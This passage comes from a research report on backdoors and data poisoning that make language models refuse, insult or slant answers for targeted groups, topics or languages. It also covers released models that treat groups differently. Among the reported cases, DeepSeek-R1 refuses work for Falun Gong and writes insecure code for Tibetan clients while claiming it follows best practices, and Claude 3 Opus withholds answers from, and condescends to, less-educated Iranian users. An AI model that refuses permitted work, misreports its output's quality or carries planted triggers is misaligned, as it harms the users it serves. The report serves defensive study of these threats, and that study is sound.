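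The researchers chose four targets: men, the Democratic Party, gamers and lawyers. For each target, they fine-tuned models on 10,000 examples, made up of 8,500 ordinary instructions, 300 standard safety examples and 1,200 examples from the attack data. They then tested each model on 100 prompts about the target and on versions of the same prompts about comparable groups. They counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a refusal phrase and GPT-4 detected no useful information after it.

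| Model | Democratic Party | Men | Gamers | Lawyers | Other topics (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 91% | 87% | 88% | 85% | 2.6% |
| Llama 13B | 93% | 88% | 90% | 88% | 2.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 93% | 88% | 90% | 91% | 2.0% |
| Falcon 7B | 90% | 86% | 89% | 88% | 2.4% |

The models refused an average of 88% to 90% of the targeted prompts across the four targets. Demographic parity differences ranged from about 85 to 88 points. The models remained about as helpful as unpoisoned ones on a standard test and still refused harmful requests.

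Some of the targets are topics rather than groups of users, since anyone can write a prompt about men or the Democratic Party. For gamers and lawyers, the researchers used questions such people would ask, so the model learned to recognise the subject. A tenant asking about a lease would presumably get the same refusal as a lawyer. The researchers also generated their own test prompts, which may resemble the training data more closely than real users' questions do.

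Al Mamun and colleagues say their attack works "in a nonbackdoor manner" because it adds no special string to the prompt. Under this report's definition, it is still a backdoor, with a semantic trigger.

### Broad and narrow targets

A poisoning rate of 12% is very high. When Al Mamun and colleagues lowered it to 2%, or 200 examples, Llama 2 7B still refused 68% of targeted prompts on average. The newer Llama 3.1 8B refused about 72% at the same poisoning rate.

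Targeting a narrower set of questions took much less poisoned data. The researchers trained models to refuse questions about the Democratic Party only when they concerned healthcare policy. With 0.2% of the data poisoned (20 examples out of 10,000), Llama 2 7B refused 73% of such questions and Llama 3.1 8B refused 76%. The researchers argue that targeting a whole group takes more poisoned data because people ask about it in many contexts, and the model keeps answering in any context that the data leaves out.

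So the number of poisoned examples needed depends on how varied the triggering requests are. Souly and colleagues' formula gave a similarly small number, but their trigger was a fixed signal that the model could recognise in any request. When the trigger is a topic, the model has to learn the topic's boundaries from examples, which is easier for one party's healthcare policy than for everything that might concern men.

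Safety training often needs only a few hundred examples, so a developer who read through them could still spot twenty refusals. Al Mamun and colleagues suggest such checks but doubt that they are practical on a large scale. The checks also don't help a developer who downloads a finished adapter and never sees its training data.

The researchers also tried federated learning, in which participants train on their private data and send only their weight changes to a central server. With one dishonest participant out of ten, the shared model refused 59% of targeted prompts and fewer than 10% of other prompts.

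Detectors that identified ordinary backdoors with about 99.5% accuracy were 5% to 13% accurate on this attack. Al Mamun and colleagues attribute the drop to the detectors' lack of information about the targeted topic.

### Why refusal is easy to extend

Al Mamun and colleagues argue that teaching a model to refuse more requests takes a smaller change than teaching it to give new answers. They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a number that is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. If a model refuses a certain prompt with probability *p* and the attacker wants to raise that to α, the smallest possible divergence is

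$$D(\alpha \parallel p) = \alpha \log\frac{\alpha}{p} + (1-\alpha)\log\frac{1-\alpha}{1-p}$$

For example, suppose a model refuses a harmless question 1% of the time. Raising that to 90% requires a KL divergence of about 3.8 nats from the original model. If the attacker instead wants an answer that the model would give once in a million attempts, reaching 90% requires about 12.1 nats. The second figure may be higher in practice because the attacker usually wants particular wording, so the model must also change the relative probabilities of different answers, whereas a refusal can keep the wording the model already uses.

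As stated, the formal result is that refusal is easier to teach than the new answer if either the model already refuses at least as often as it gives that answer, or the new answer requires some change of wording. This is slightly too strong, because the second condition is not enough by itself. If the model already gave the desired kind of answer half the time, adjusting its wording slightly could be easier than teaching it to refuse. But the first condition will normally hold when an attacker wants something a safety-trained model hardly ever writes.

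The KL divergence also compares outputs, and a small change in outputs may not mean a small change in weights. So the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 100 prompts paired with refusals, and separately on the same prompts paired with answers the model would not be expected to give. Training towards refusal produced a lower loss and smaller weight updates.

Better evidence comes from *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey that reran several published attacks on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. One attack, which has no trigger, can teach a model either to refuse ordinary requests or to mention a certain brand. With 10% of the data poisoned in both cases, the models refused 24% to 27% of ordinary requests but mentioned the brand in only 4% to 7% of answers. This fits the argument, although an irrelevant brand name is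 unusually awkward to work into an answer.

The attack probably does not require existing safety training. Meta released the original Llama models without it, yet in Al Mamun and colleagues' main experiment these models refused targeted prompts almost as often as Llama 2 did. With 12% of the fine-tuning data poisoned, the data may have taught them to refuse from scratch. The head start that the theory attributes to safety training should matter more when there are few poisoned examples.

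### From a refusal to a decision

Al Mamun and colleagues also tested whether the refusals carried over to finished applications. They first built a version of ChatDoctor, an open medical chatbot, from a Llama 7B model with a poisoned adapter that targeted South Asian patients. They then trained it on 10,000 exchanges between doctors and patients, as ChatDoctor's normal recipe requires. ChatDoctor's interface asks for the user's ethnicity at the start, which gives the model the information that triggers the refusals.

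With 1% of the earlier data poisoned, the chatbot refused 23 of 100 medical questions from patients listed as South Asian. It hardly ever refused the same questions from patients of other ethnicities. With only 100 questions, the true refusal rate for South Asian patients could be about 16% to 32%, but the gap between the groups is far too large to be chance. The 23% figure is more realistic than most of this kind because a trigger based on a profile field would reach nearly everyone in the group.

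The researchers repeated the test with Llama 2 7B on nine other kinds of service, including career advice, education and marketing, with user profiles in the prompts. At a poisoning rate of 1%, refusal rates were as high as 40% for the targeted group but stayed below 10% for other groups.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 13B to screen CVs by summarising each one and then deciding whether the candidate suited the job. The poisoned examples taught it to refuse to summarise CVs from Stanford graduates. A refusal contains none of the qualifications the job requires, so the second step rejects the candidate, who never sees the refusal. With 1% of the data poisoned, the system rejected 27 of 100 suitable Stanford graduates. It rejected 2% of the same CVs when they named other universities.

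The paper gives the demographic parity difference as about 27%, but by its own definition the gap between these two rates is 25 percentage points. Stanford graduates are not an obviously vulnerable group, and the paper seems to use them for demonstration. The same method could target an ethnic or religious group through a college whose students mostly belong to it, but it would miss members of the group who didn't go there and affect the college's other graduates.

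If the chatbot refuses to answer a patient, the patient can rephrase the question, leave out their ethnicity or go elsewhere. But a rejected applicant sees an ordinary rejection, and would not suspect anything else without knowing how the system treated similar candidates.

### What further fine-tuning left behind

The medical chatbot's refusals persisted through 50 passes over the clean medical data. In another test, Al Mamun and colleagues fine-tuned a poisoned Llama 2 7B on 1,000 clean examples about cricket, for up to 150 passes. At the end, it still refused 27% of prompts about men, 26% about the Democratic Party, 20% from lawyers and 19% from gamers. Llama 2 7B refused 88% to 93% of such prompts in the main experiment, so the extra training removed most of the effect.

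The cricket examples were unrelated to the four targets, so this was a weaker attempt at removal than the targeted training that Souly and colleagues tried. A developer could try to remove a bias against lawyers by adding answered legal questions to the training data, but would first have to suspect that lawyers were a target.

### Language as the trigger

*BadLingual* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the user's language as the trigger instead of a keyword. (This is a different Wang and Li from those of *BackdoorAlign*.) In this attack, the attacker publishes a model that works normally for most people but misbehaves for anyone who writes in a particular language, such as German.

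They trained the model to misbehave in two ways. The first is a fixed insult to the intelligence of people who speak the language, which harms the user openly. The second is a fixed wrong answer, "The option is A", to every multiple-choice question, which is a crude way of making the model less helpful.

In the basic version of the attack, the attacker knows what task people will use the model for. With 5% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in most tests, across 15 trigger languages. For example, on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, a Llama 3.1 8B model gave the insult to 99% of German questions and the fixed wrong answer to 94%. Its accuracy in English did not fall. One exception was a GLM-4 9B model that gave the insult to only 26% of Italian science questions.

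The trigger was less general than these figures suggest. A Llama model trained on CommonsenseQA with German as its trigger answered 98% of German questions from that set with the insult. The rate was 70% for school science questions, 50% for school mathematics and under 20% for three other sets. The model had learned to react to German in a certain kind of question, much as Al Mamun and colleagues' models kept answering in contexts missing from the poisoned data.

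Wang and colleagues then tested models trained on everyday conversation instead of any of the six tasks. The basic version succeeded 37.61% of the time on average. They also developed an improved version meant to work whatever the user asks. The table gives the basic version's average success rate over the six tasks, followed by the improved version's.

| Model | German | Italian | French |
|---|---|---|---|
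| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% → 56% | 29% → 23% | 41% → 78% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57% → 68% | 43% → 54% | 67% → 89% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20% → 16% | 14% → 38% | 17% → 25% |

The paper highlights its largest improvement, 37.35 percentage points, for Llama and French. Across all nine combinations, the average rose 12 points, from 37.6% to 49.6%, and the improved version did worse in two. Qwen was hard to attack with either version. The poisoned Qwen models often answered in Chinese, and Wang and colleagues suspect that Chinese dominated the model's earlier instruction training.

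The six-task test covered only the insult. The researchers left out wrong answers because an attacker who doesn't know what users will ask can't choose a wrong answer in advance. Their evidence of worse service to a language group therefore comes only from tasks the attacker knew beforehand, where the planted answer was always the same. That answer, "The option is A", is sometimes correct, and a user who got it for every question would soon notice. An insult in every reply would be even more noticeable.

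Wang and colleagues describe language as a precise way to target a group, but they don't test this in their main results. They checked for false activations mostly on English questions, which are an easy comparison for a German trigger. The rate was close to zero in nearly every case, though one DeepSeek model reached 41%. They don't report in those tests whether, for example, an Italian trigger also affects people who write in Spanish. Many people also use chatbots in a second language, so a language trigger would miss some members of the group and affect some outsiders.

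Translating every prompt into English before the model processes it would remove the trigger. But translation introduces errors and loses knowledge tied to a language and its culture, so Wang and colleagues advise against doing it for all prompts.

### Whether a trigger carries over to other languages

If a trigger phrase or topic planted in one language automatically works in others, an attacker could poison data in a language that few developers can check and affect users of other languages. Three studies have tested whether triggers carry over this way, with very different results.

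*TuBA* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that backdoors transferred strongly between languages. The researchers fine-tuned BLOOM, an open multilingual model with 7.1 billion parameters, on instructions in 12 languages. They poisoned a fifth of the examples in one language, or 1.7% of the whole set, and tested the other languages with a translated trigger. When the backdoor was designed to produce a hateful sentence, poisoning Chinese alone made it work more than half the time in English and Vietnamese. Poisoning both Portuguese and Vietnamese brought the average success rate across all 12 languages to 71%, with rates above 98% in English, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese.

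He and colleagues also tested selective refusal. After they poisoned the Spanish and Indonesian training data with refusals written in English, the trigger worked more than 80% of the time in six other languages. Refusals written in the user's own language transferred less well, presumably because the model had to get both the language and the behaviour right. With GPT-4o, a much stronger model, the average success rate was 99% across 26 languages. They concluded that more capable models are more susceptible to this kind of transfer.

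Beniwal, Panda and Singh (2025), in *Char-mander Buse mBackdoor!*, found that how well a backdoor transfers between languages depends heavily on the model. They trained three models to label text in six languages as toxic or harmless, and a rare string made the models label neutral sentences as toxic. They poisoned one language at a time, at a rate of 3.3%, and report average success rates of 71.6% for Gemma 7B, 18.38% for Llama 3.1 8B and 13.48% for Aya 8B.

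Those averages include the cases in which the test language was the poisoned one, where the backdoor should work anyway. Leaving these out gives a better measure of transfer:

| Model | Published average | Same language only | Other languages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 71.6% | 97.5% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.4% | 55.6% | 10.9% |
| Aya 8B | 13.5% | 74.8% | 1.2% |

The trigger hardly carried over between languages in Aya. Even in Gemma, it depended on which language was poisoned. Poisoning the English training data made the trigger work on 93% of Hindi inputs, but poisoning the Hindi data made it work on less than 1% of English inputs.

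Li and colleagues found no transfer between languages when they repeated the *TuBA* experiment on two Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 4 billion. They poisoned either English or Chinese, prepared the poisoned answers in two ways, and tested the languages they had not poisoned. The success rate was 0% in all 24 combinations. They suggest that these models are too small to represent different languages in a shared way, and note that He and colleagues also saw transfer increase with BLOOM's size.

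However, some of these backdoors barely worked in the language they were planted in. In the 3B Llama model, poisoning English gave a success rate of about 1% in English, so there was almost no effect to transfer to other languages. The result is more informative for Chinese, where the backdoor worked considerably better.

Size and multilingual ability can't be the whole explanation, because Aya's developers built it to be multilingual and it showed the least transfer of the three 8B-class models. The languages in a model's pretraining data probably matter. In one of He and colleagues' tests, the trigger failed to carry over to German, Russian, Japanese, Korean and Thai, none of which they list among BLOOM's training languages. The behaviour matters too, since producing a fixed sentence, refusing a request and assigning a toxicity label are different tasks for the model. Nobody has varied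 these factors one at a time, so a developer can't assume that clean data in one language protects its speakers from poisoned data in another.

### When the model's builder plants the bias

In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues consider a model builder who fine-tunes a model to influence public opinion. Like anyone who publishes a checkpoint, the builder can use as much poisoned data as it takes to create the bias.

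Das and colleagues ran more than 1,000 evaluations on Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They tried to make the models write more negatively or positively about abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI, with poisoning rates from 5% to 100%. Some backdoors responded to the topic itself and others to particular words. GPT-5-nano rated each answer's negativity from 0 to 10, and the researchers divided the rating by 10.

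The unpoisoned 7B model scored 0.13. The most effective method, which used the topic as the trigger and training answers written by GPT-4, averaged 0.37 or 0.48, depending on how the researchers arranged those answers. The other methods averaged between 0.17 and 0.29. The strongest backdoor therefore shifted the model by about three and a half points on a ten-point scale, a clear slant but well short of uniform hostility.

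Making the model more positive hardly worked. The best average score was 0.11, only 0.02 below the starting score, partly because the original model already wrote favourably about all three topics and no score can fall below zero. Das and colleagues also found that the model gave the positive training answers a lower probability than the negative ones, which would make them harder to learn.

In their survey, Li and colleagues used a similar method to try to make small models negative about Joe Biden, with 1% of the data poisoned. The trigger picked out the topic very accurately but produced the opposite bias. About 70% of the answers about Biden were positive and none were negative, while at most 0.5% of answers about comparable topics were positive. Li and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.1, which wrote the poisoned answers, made them less hostile than intended, or that it judged sentiment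 differently from the original study's evaluator.

Das and colleagues' poisoned models mostly kept their general ability. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the original 7B model scored 0.46, and most of the poisoned ones came within 0.05 of that. The model with the highest negativity score, 0.61 on Joe Biden, scored only 0.21 on MMLU, which is worse than guessing, so a buyer would have noticed that something was wrong with it.

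The researchers then tried two methods of removing the bias. One left the strongest negative backdoor largely in place and made the models worse at MMLU. The other worked better, but it requires running a clean reference model alongside the suspect one, which doubles the memory.

These backdoors target a subject, and everyone who asks about it gets the slanted answer. They could harm a group if the subject were a religion or a nationality, but Das and colleagues did not test either kind of subject or report negativity scores for unrelated topics. At a poisoning rate of 100%, where the training data has no clean examples, some of the measured negativity may be a general change of tone rather than an effect of the trigger.

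## Observations of released models that treat groups differently

In the experiments so far, researchers knew the trigger because they had planted it. People who study a released model seldom have its training data or a clean version for comparison. They can change one detail in a prompt, such as the group it names, and check whether the answers change. If they do, the cause may be a planted trigger, an unintended effect of training, or chance.

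### Insecure code for a client in Tibet

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a difference in how groups are treated by DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released that January. CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, tested whether the model writes less secure code when the prompt mentions topics that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive.

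CrowdStrike's researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas, including web development, databases and cryptography, and varied only the system prompt. The plain version described the model only as a helpful assistant that generates code. Other versions added a type of client, a political setting or both, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". With 121 versions of the system prompt, 50 tasks and five attempts at each, every model produced 30,250 responses. CrowdStrike ran the published weights itself, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not have affected the results.

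Another language model gave each response a vulnerability score from 1 to 5. To check this judge, one person scored 85 randomly chosen responses on the same scale. The judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

With the plain prompt, 19% of R1's responses contained vulnerable code. When the prompt described the client as an industrial control system "based in Tibet", 27.2% did. That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the original rate, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. If this is a backdoor, it is weak compared with the planted triggers in earlier sections, which often worked most of the time.

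Some individual responses were much worse than the average. When asked for code to process PayPal payments, R1 wrote a secure version with the plain prompt. When the code was for a financial institution in Tibet, R1 put secret values directly in the code, handled users' data unsafely and produced invalid PHP, but still said the result followed PayPal's best practices. In a follow-up test, R1 built a website for Uyghurs with a sign-up page and an administrators' panel that anyone could open without logging in. The researchers repeated this test several times and found severe flaws every time. A website for a football fan club had less severe flaws.

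### Refusals for Falun Gong

R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, while Western models almost always wrote the code. This is selective refusal, the effect that Al Mamun and colleagues planted, and it is much larger than the difference in code security.

R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so CrowdStrike could examine what came before the refusals. R1 sometimes wrote that Falun Gong was "a sensitive group" and that helping it might be against policy. It then wrote a detailed plan for the task, often with pieces of code, but its answer was a one-sentence apology. Because no outside filter was running, the refusal must have come from the model's weights.

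### Whether the difference could be chance

Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected that CrowdStrike had picked out particularly bad results, because it published a vulnerability rate for only one very specific client. The list of modifiers is consistent with 121 versions of the prompt (12 × 9 + 13), if 12 general settings were each combined with nine political ones (both counts include a blank) and 13 named organisations were used without a political setting. Under that design, 12 versions would have mentioned Tibet.

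The highest of many measurements is likely to be too high, because chance helps determine which one comes out highest. CrowdStrike reports that several modifiers gave significantly different results from the plain prompt, but it doesn't name the statistical test or mention a correction for the number of comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, 120 comparisons would produce about six significant differences even if no modifier had any effect.

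The Tibetan result alone could be due to chance. Each version of the prompt produced 250 responses, so 19% and 27.2% are about 48 and 68 vulnerable responses. If the responses are independent and the baseline also comes from 250 of them, the *p*-value is about 0.03. Among 120 harmless modifiers, one would expect three or four differences at least that large by chance, some in the other direction.

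Chance is a poorer explanation for the whole pattern. CrowdStrike singles out the modifiers that mention Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, but if the differences were random, drug companies or carmakers would have been just as likely to stand out. The researchers also found much the same biases, often stronger, in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on R1's answers. The rates for all 121 versions would show whether results are consistently worse for the sensitive subjects. Choosing the triggers in advance and collecting new responses would be a more convincing test.

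The judge could also have created part of the difference. A website for Uyghurs usually has the word "Uyghur" somewhere in its code, so the judge's scores could have depended on which client the code was for. If the judge's error rate was the same for every client, the real difference would be larger than the measured one. But if it scored politically charged code more strictly, it could have produced a difference where none existed. Removing the groups' names from the code before scoring would rule this out.

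### Tests of later models

The closest follow-up is Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026), which tested four newer Chinese models and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6, with prompts in the style of CrowdStrike's. Booz Allen is an American defence contractor that sells cybersecurity services, and its report recommends banning Chinese models from US government work.

When the system prompt said the code was for a US federal agency, the vulnerability score rose by 130% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. It rose by 5% to 20% for DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5, stayed level for Kimi K2.5 and fell by 18% for Claude. DeepSeek's newer model therefore showed a modest effect at most, and the client was of a different kind from those in CrowdStrike's tests. The samples were also small. Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of 3,389 test runs for vulnerabilities, because the models refused so many requests.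 If the scored runs were spread evenly over the five models and 27 versions of the prompt, each combination would have fewer than eight.

Booz Allen's researchers tested refusals with pairs of requests from US government agencies, identical except that one concerned China and the other Russia. The pairs served as a control, since a model that refuses to work for the US government should refuse both. The report states that the Chinese models refused the China version and completed the Russia version "in all cases". This contradicts its own chart, in which no model's average refusal rate on the China tasks is above 80%.

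DeepSeek V4-Pro also refused to build a web application for a Falun Gong organisation in at least one run. Its reasoning included the fact that China bans the group and the conclusion that it was better to decline. R1's reasoning contained a plan for the work before the refusal, so the two models may reach the same refusal in different ways, although a single example isn't enough to establish that.

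Ordinary details about a client seem to make little difference. *SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) asked six models, including R1, for code using neutral prompts and prompts set in an industry such as energy, healthcare or defence. Automatic scanners flagged 14.0% of the programs written from neutral prompts and 11.4% of those written from industry prompts. The difference was not statistically significant, either overall or for any of the eight industries.

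This makes it less likely that any specific setting at all would worsen a model's code. But the researchers did not test political triggers, and R1 wrote code for only 43% of their prompts, so the results are weaker evidence about R1 than about the other models. The researchers also read 90 programs from categories where the scanners had flagged nothing, and found flaws in 24.

### Attacks on working apps

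*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, October 2026) describes a stricter test of a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder. Luria's company, Hirundo, had the model repeatedly build the same web service, with user accounts and storage for private text, changing only the client named in the system prompt. Hirundo then ran each app and attacked it with ready-made exploits instead of asking a judge to rate the code, so a biased judge could not have produced the differences.

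*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), a report on the study by the anoni.net community, gives the rates behind Hirundo's three main results:

| Client | Compared with | Problem | Client's rate | Comparison rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US defence contractor | Chinese defence contractor | An attack succeeded | 70% | 59% |
| Hong Kong democracy group | Neutral client | Any user could read everyone's private text | Nearly half | About a third |
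| US defence contractor, with security instructions | Neutral client, with security instructions | An attack succeeded | 74% | 59% |

According to Hirundo's own tests, the three differences are unlikely to be due to chance. However, each row uses a different comparison, and Hirundo had many to choose from, with four kinds of client and two kinds of problem. Hirundo also used only one task, which had shown the clearest gap in a small sample of 11. Most of the apps had weaknesses regardless of the client, so the client's name made a bad result somewhat worse. As of 1 November 2026, anoni.net had found no independent replication.

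Hirundo, which sells this kind of modification, then trained the model further to remove its political bias, and none of the three differences remained significant. Luria takes this result as proof that the weakness is in the weights, which was already clear because Hirundo ran the model itself. The result also suggests that the political bias and the insecure code may have a common source. However, the differences may still exist without being significant, and in another comparison the modified model still wrote significantly worse code for the US contractor than for a neutral client.

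### Deliberate training or a side effect

There is good evidence that Chinese models treat political subjects differently. According to anoni.net's summary of a February 2026 study in *PNAS Nexus*, models from China refused more of the 145 political questions than models from elsewhere, and their answers were shorter and less accurate. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the language made less difference than the model's country of origin. Chinese law requires public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", which gives developers a reason to train for such refusals but no obvious reason to train for insecure code.

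CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek did so on purpose. It suggests that the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow subject also makes its behaviour worse in areas the training did not cover. Political training may have taught R1 to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad qualities. When one of those words appears in the system prompt, the association could then affect the answer, including the code. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause.

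The kind of damage could help distinguish between the two explanations. A saboteur would want code that runs and looks sound but contains a flaw an intruder can exploit. A general negative association should also worsen work that is no use to an intruder, such as essays or arithmetic, and should cause ordinary mistakes as well as security flaws. The invalid PHP for the Tibetan bank fits the second explanation better, but it is only one response. Anyone can download R1, so it would be easy to test it on other kinds of work for the same clients.

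R1's reasoning before it writes insecure code could also help show whether it was deliberately trained to do so, but the traces that CrowdStrike quotes come from refusals. Syros and colleagues' backdoored models mentioned their trigger before acting on it, so a deliberately trained model might do the same, although a trace that didn't mention the trigger would prove little. One trace in Booz Allen's appendix suggests that training a model to refuse might sometimes make its code worse without stopping it from answering. MiniMax's reasoning on a missile-telemetry task cited a rule against military work, but the model wrote the code anyway, with six references to software packages that don't exist.

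Researchers could test the side-effect explanation by fine-tuning a model on political answers alone and comparing the code it writes for Tibetan and neutral clients. If a difference appeared, R1's behaviour could be explained without sabotage. Hirundo's removal experiment can't distinguish a side effect from sabotage, because training a model to drop its political bias could also erase a trigger that somebody had planted on the same names. Hirundo says its study cannot show whether anyone intended the effect, and Booz Allen says it has no proof of intent. The most direct evidence would be DeepSeek's training data, which would show whether insecure code appeared alongside these names.

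### Unequal refusals in ordinary models

Models can treat groups unequally even when nobody suspects sabotage. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B with 800 harmful requests, such as one for an article claiming that a group does not deserve healthcare. They wrote a version of each request for each of 41 groups, which made 32,800 prompts. Versions of the same request differed only in the group's name.

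The models refused versions of a request that targeted some groups more often than versions that targeted others. Among religious groups, all three models refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims and least often when it was Taoists. Mexicans were among the three nationalities with the highest refusal rates in every model, while Americans, Canadians and French people were among those with the lowest. Gemini and Llama refused more often when the target was transgender people than when it was men or women, but GPT-4o showed no significant difference by gender.

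These requests were harmful, so a refusal protects the group instead of denying it help. The disadvantaged groups are those the model more readily writes abuse about, and these were often majority groups. This is the reverse of the selective refusal that Al Mamun and colleagues planted, but it shows that changing only the group's name in a request can change whether a model refuses. The researchers ran each prompt only once. Their automatic classifier was very accurate for full refusals (an F1 score of 98%) but poor at telling willing answers from those with a disclaimer, so the refusal rates are the more dependable results.

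Khorramrouz and Levy did not investigate why the models treat groups differently. Developers may have given the models more examples of abuse against some groups than against others. Kim and Kim's model, which refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, shows how a model can learn to react to particular words. A group's name could work in the same way.

### Worse answers for some users

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) is a more direct precedent for degraded helpfulness. The researchers tested whether GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B still answered multiple-choice questions correctly when each question followed a short description of the user. In one experiment, the descriptions had similar wording and the same hobbies but differed in the user's country and education. The table gives the share of 1,000 school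 science questions that each model answered correctly.

| User | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No description | 95.6% | 96.2% | 88.7% |
| American, more education | 94.1% | 95.4% | 67.4% |
| American, less education | 91.7% | 96.2% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, more education | 94.8% | 96.0% | 77.0% |
| Iranian, less education | 69.3% | 95.4% | 66.0% |

Less education lowered Claude's accuracy by about 25 points for the Iranian user but by only about two points for the American. Neither country nor schooling had much effect without the other, so a tester who varied one at a time could have missed most of the problem. GPT-4 showed no significant differences here. Llama did worse with every description, including the educated American's, so most of its drop seems to come from having a user description in the prompt at all.

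Some of Claude's lost accuracy came from refusals, which count as wrong answers. Across the study's two sets of questions, Claude refused 10.9% of the time when the user was described as foreign with little education, and 3.6% when the prompt didn't describe the user. It declined to tell a less educated Iranian user which day of the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs on, though it answered the same question for everyone else. The researchers found condescending or mocking language in 44% of Claude's refusals to less educated users, and some of these refusals imitated broken English.

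The descriptions were partly caricatures, and few people introduce themselves this way before a science question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the effect, but they note that chatbots with a memory feature now store personal details and use them in later conversations. All three models date from 2024 or earlier and are outdated, but newer models can still react to a user's identity, as Gemma 3 did in *Dialect vs Demographics*.

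Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that human feedback may be partly responsible. Annotators who know little about a subject may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, and training may discourage a model from answering people it might mislead. If many honest annotators share a prejudice about who can handle a technical answer, their ratings could teach a model to treat those users differently, much as the dishonest annotator's ratings did in Rando and Tramèr's experiment.

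## Why worse answers are harder to detect than refusals

In Poole-Dayan and colleagues' experiment, Claude refused some of the less educated Iranian user's questions and gave wrong answers to others. A real user would have noticed the refusals but probably not the wrong answers, because people who ask a science question usually don't know the answer. The researchers could detect both because they had an answer key and had asked the same questions with other user descriptions.

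A refusal is visible in a single response. The user knows the model didn't help, and a tester can count refusals by searching for stock phrases. To recognise a worse answer, someone has to compare it with the right answer or with what the same model would have written without the trigger. A user rarely has either. A tester can obtain them, but one bad answer still proves little, because every model makes mistakes. CrowdStrike found vulnerable code in 19% of DeepSeek-R1's responses even when the prompt didn't describe the client, so one flawed program for a client in Tibet could be an ordinary error.

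Existing differences between groups can also hide a planted one. Models usually do better in languages with more training text. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly in English and 70% in Swahili, and a backdoor accounts for five of the ten points. A tester who found the gap could attribute all of it to the difference in training text. To isolate the backdoor's effect, the tester would need to compare the model with a clean version of it or, less reliably, with similar models. Refusal rates can also differ between languages for innocent reasons, but a backdoor that makes the model refuse most of a group's requests produces a gap too large to explain that way.

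### Drops in quality that a developer missed

Even a developer with full access to its own model can be slow to recognise a drop in quality. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three software bugs that intermittently made Claude's answers worse. The first, which sent requests to the wrong servers, began on 5 August and affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Users complained, but Anthropic found their reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. A routine change on 29 August increased the number of misrouted requests, and two days later the bug affected 16% of requests in the worst hour. Anthropic fixed the bug on 4 September. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

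Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar case from spring 2026, in which three changes to its coding tool made it worse for different users at different times. One change was an instruction to keep answers short, and weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality from it. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines from the system prompt one at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop.

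Nobody was trying to hide these bugs, and complaints from many users eventually led Anthropic to investigate. A backdoor aimed at a small group would produce fewer complaints. However, the bugs were hard to reproduce because they came and went, while a reliable trigger would produce bad answers whenever a tester happened to use it.

### How many responses a test needs

The number of responses needed to detect a difference depends mostly on its size. *Statistical primer*, a guide to planning sample sizes, gives a formula for comparing two rates, *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, whose average is *p̄*:

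$$n = \frac{\left(z_{\alpha}\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + z_{\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here *n* is the number of responses per group. For a 5% risk of a false alarm, *z*<sub>α</sub> is 1.96. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, called 80% power, *z*<sub>β</sub> is 0.842.

For CrowdStrike's rates of vulnerable code, 19% and 27.2%, the numerator is 2.78 and the denominator is 0.082<sup>2</sup>, or 0.0067, so the test needs about 414 responses per group. For refusals, CrowdStrike's rate for Falun Gong is 45%, and we can assume a rate of 2% for ordinary requests. The numerator is then similar, at 2.59, but the denominator is 0.43<sup>2</sup>, or 0.185, so about 14 responses per group are enough. The formula is rough for such small samples, and an exact test would need a few more.

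A tester who doesn't know the trigger has to try many candidates, and each one adds another chance of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the 5% false-alarm risk by the number of comparisons. *Methods to adjust for multiple comparisons* recommends it for planning clinical trials with several outcomes. With 121 candidates, the same as the number of versions CrowdStrike had of its prompt, *z*<sub>α</sub> rises to about 3.53.

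| Difference to detect | Responses per group, one candidate | Responses per group, 121 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable code: 19% and 27.2% | 414 | 1,009 |
| Refusals: 2% and 45% | 14 | 35 |

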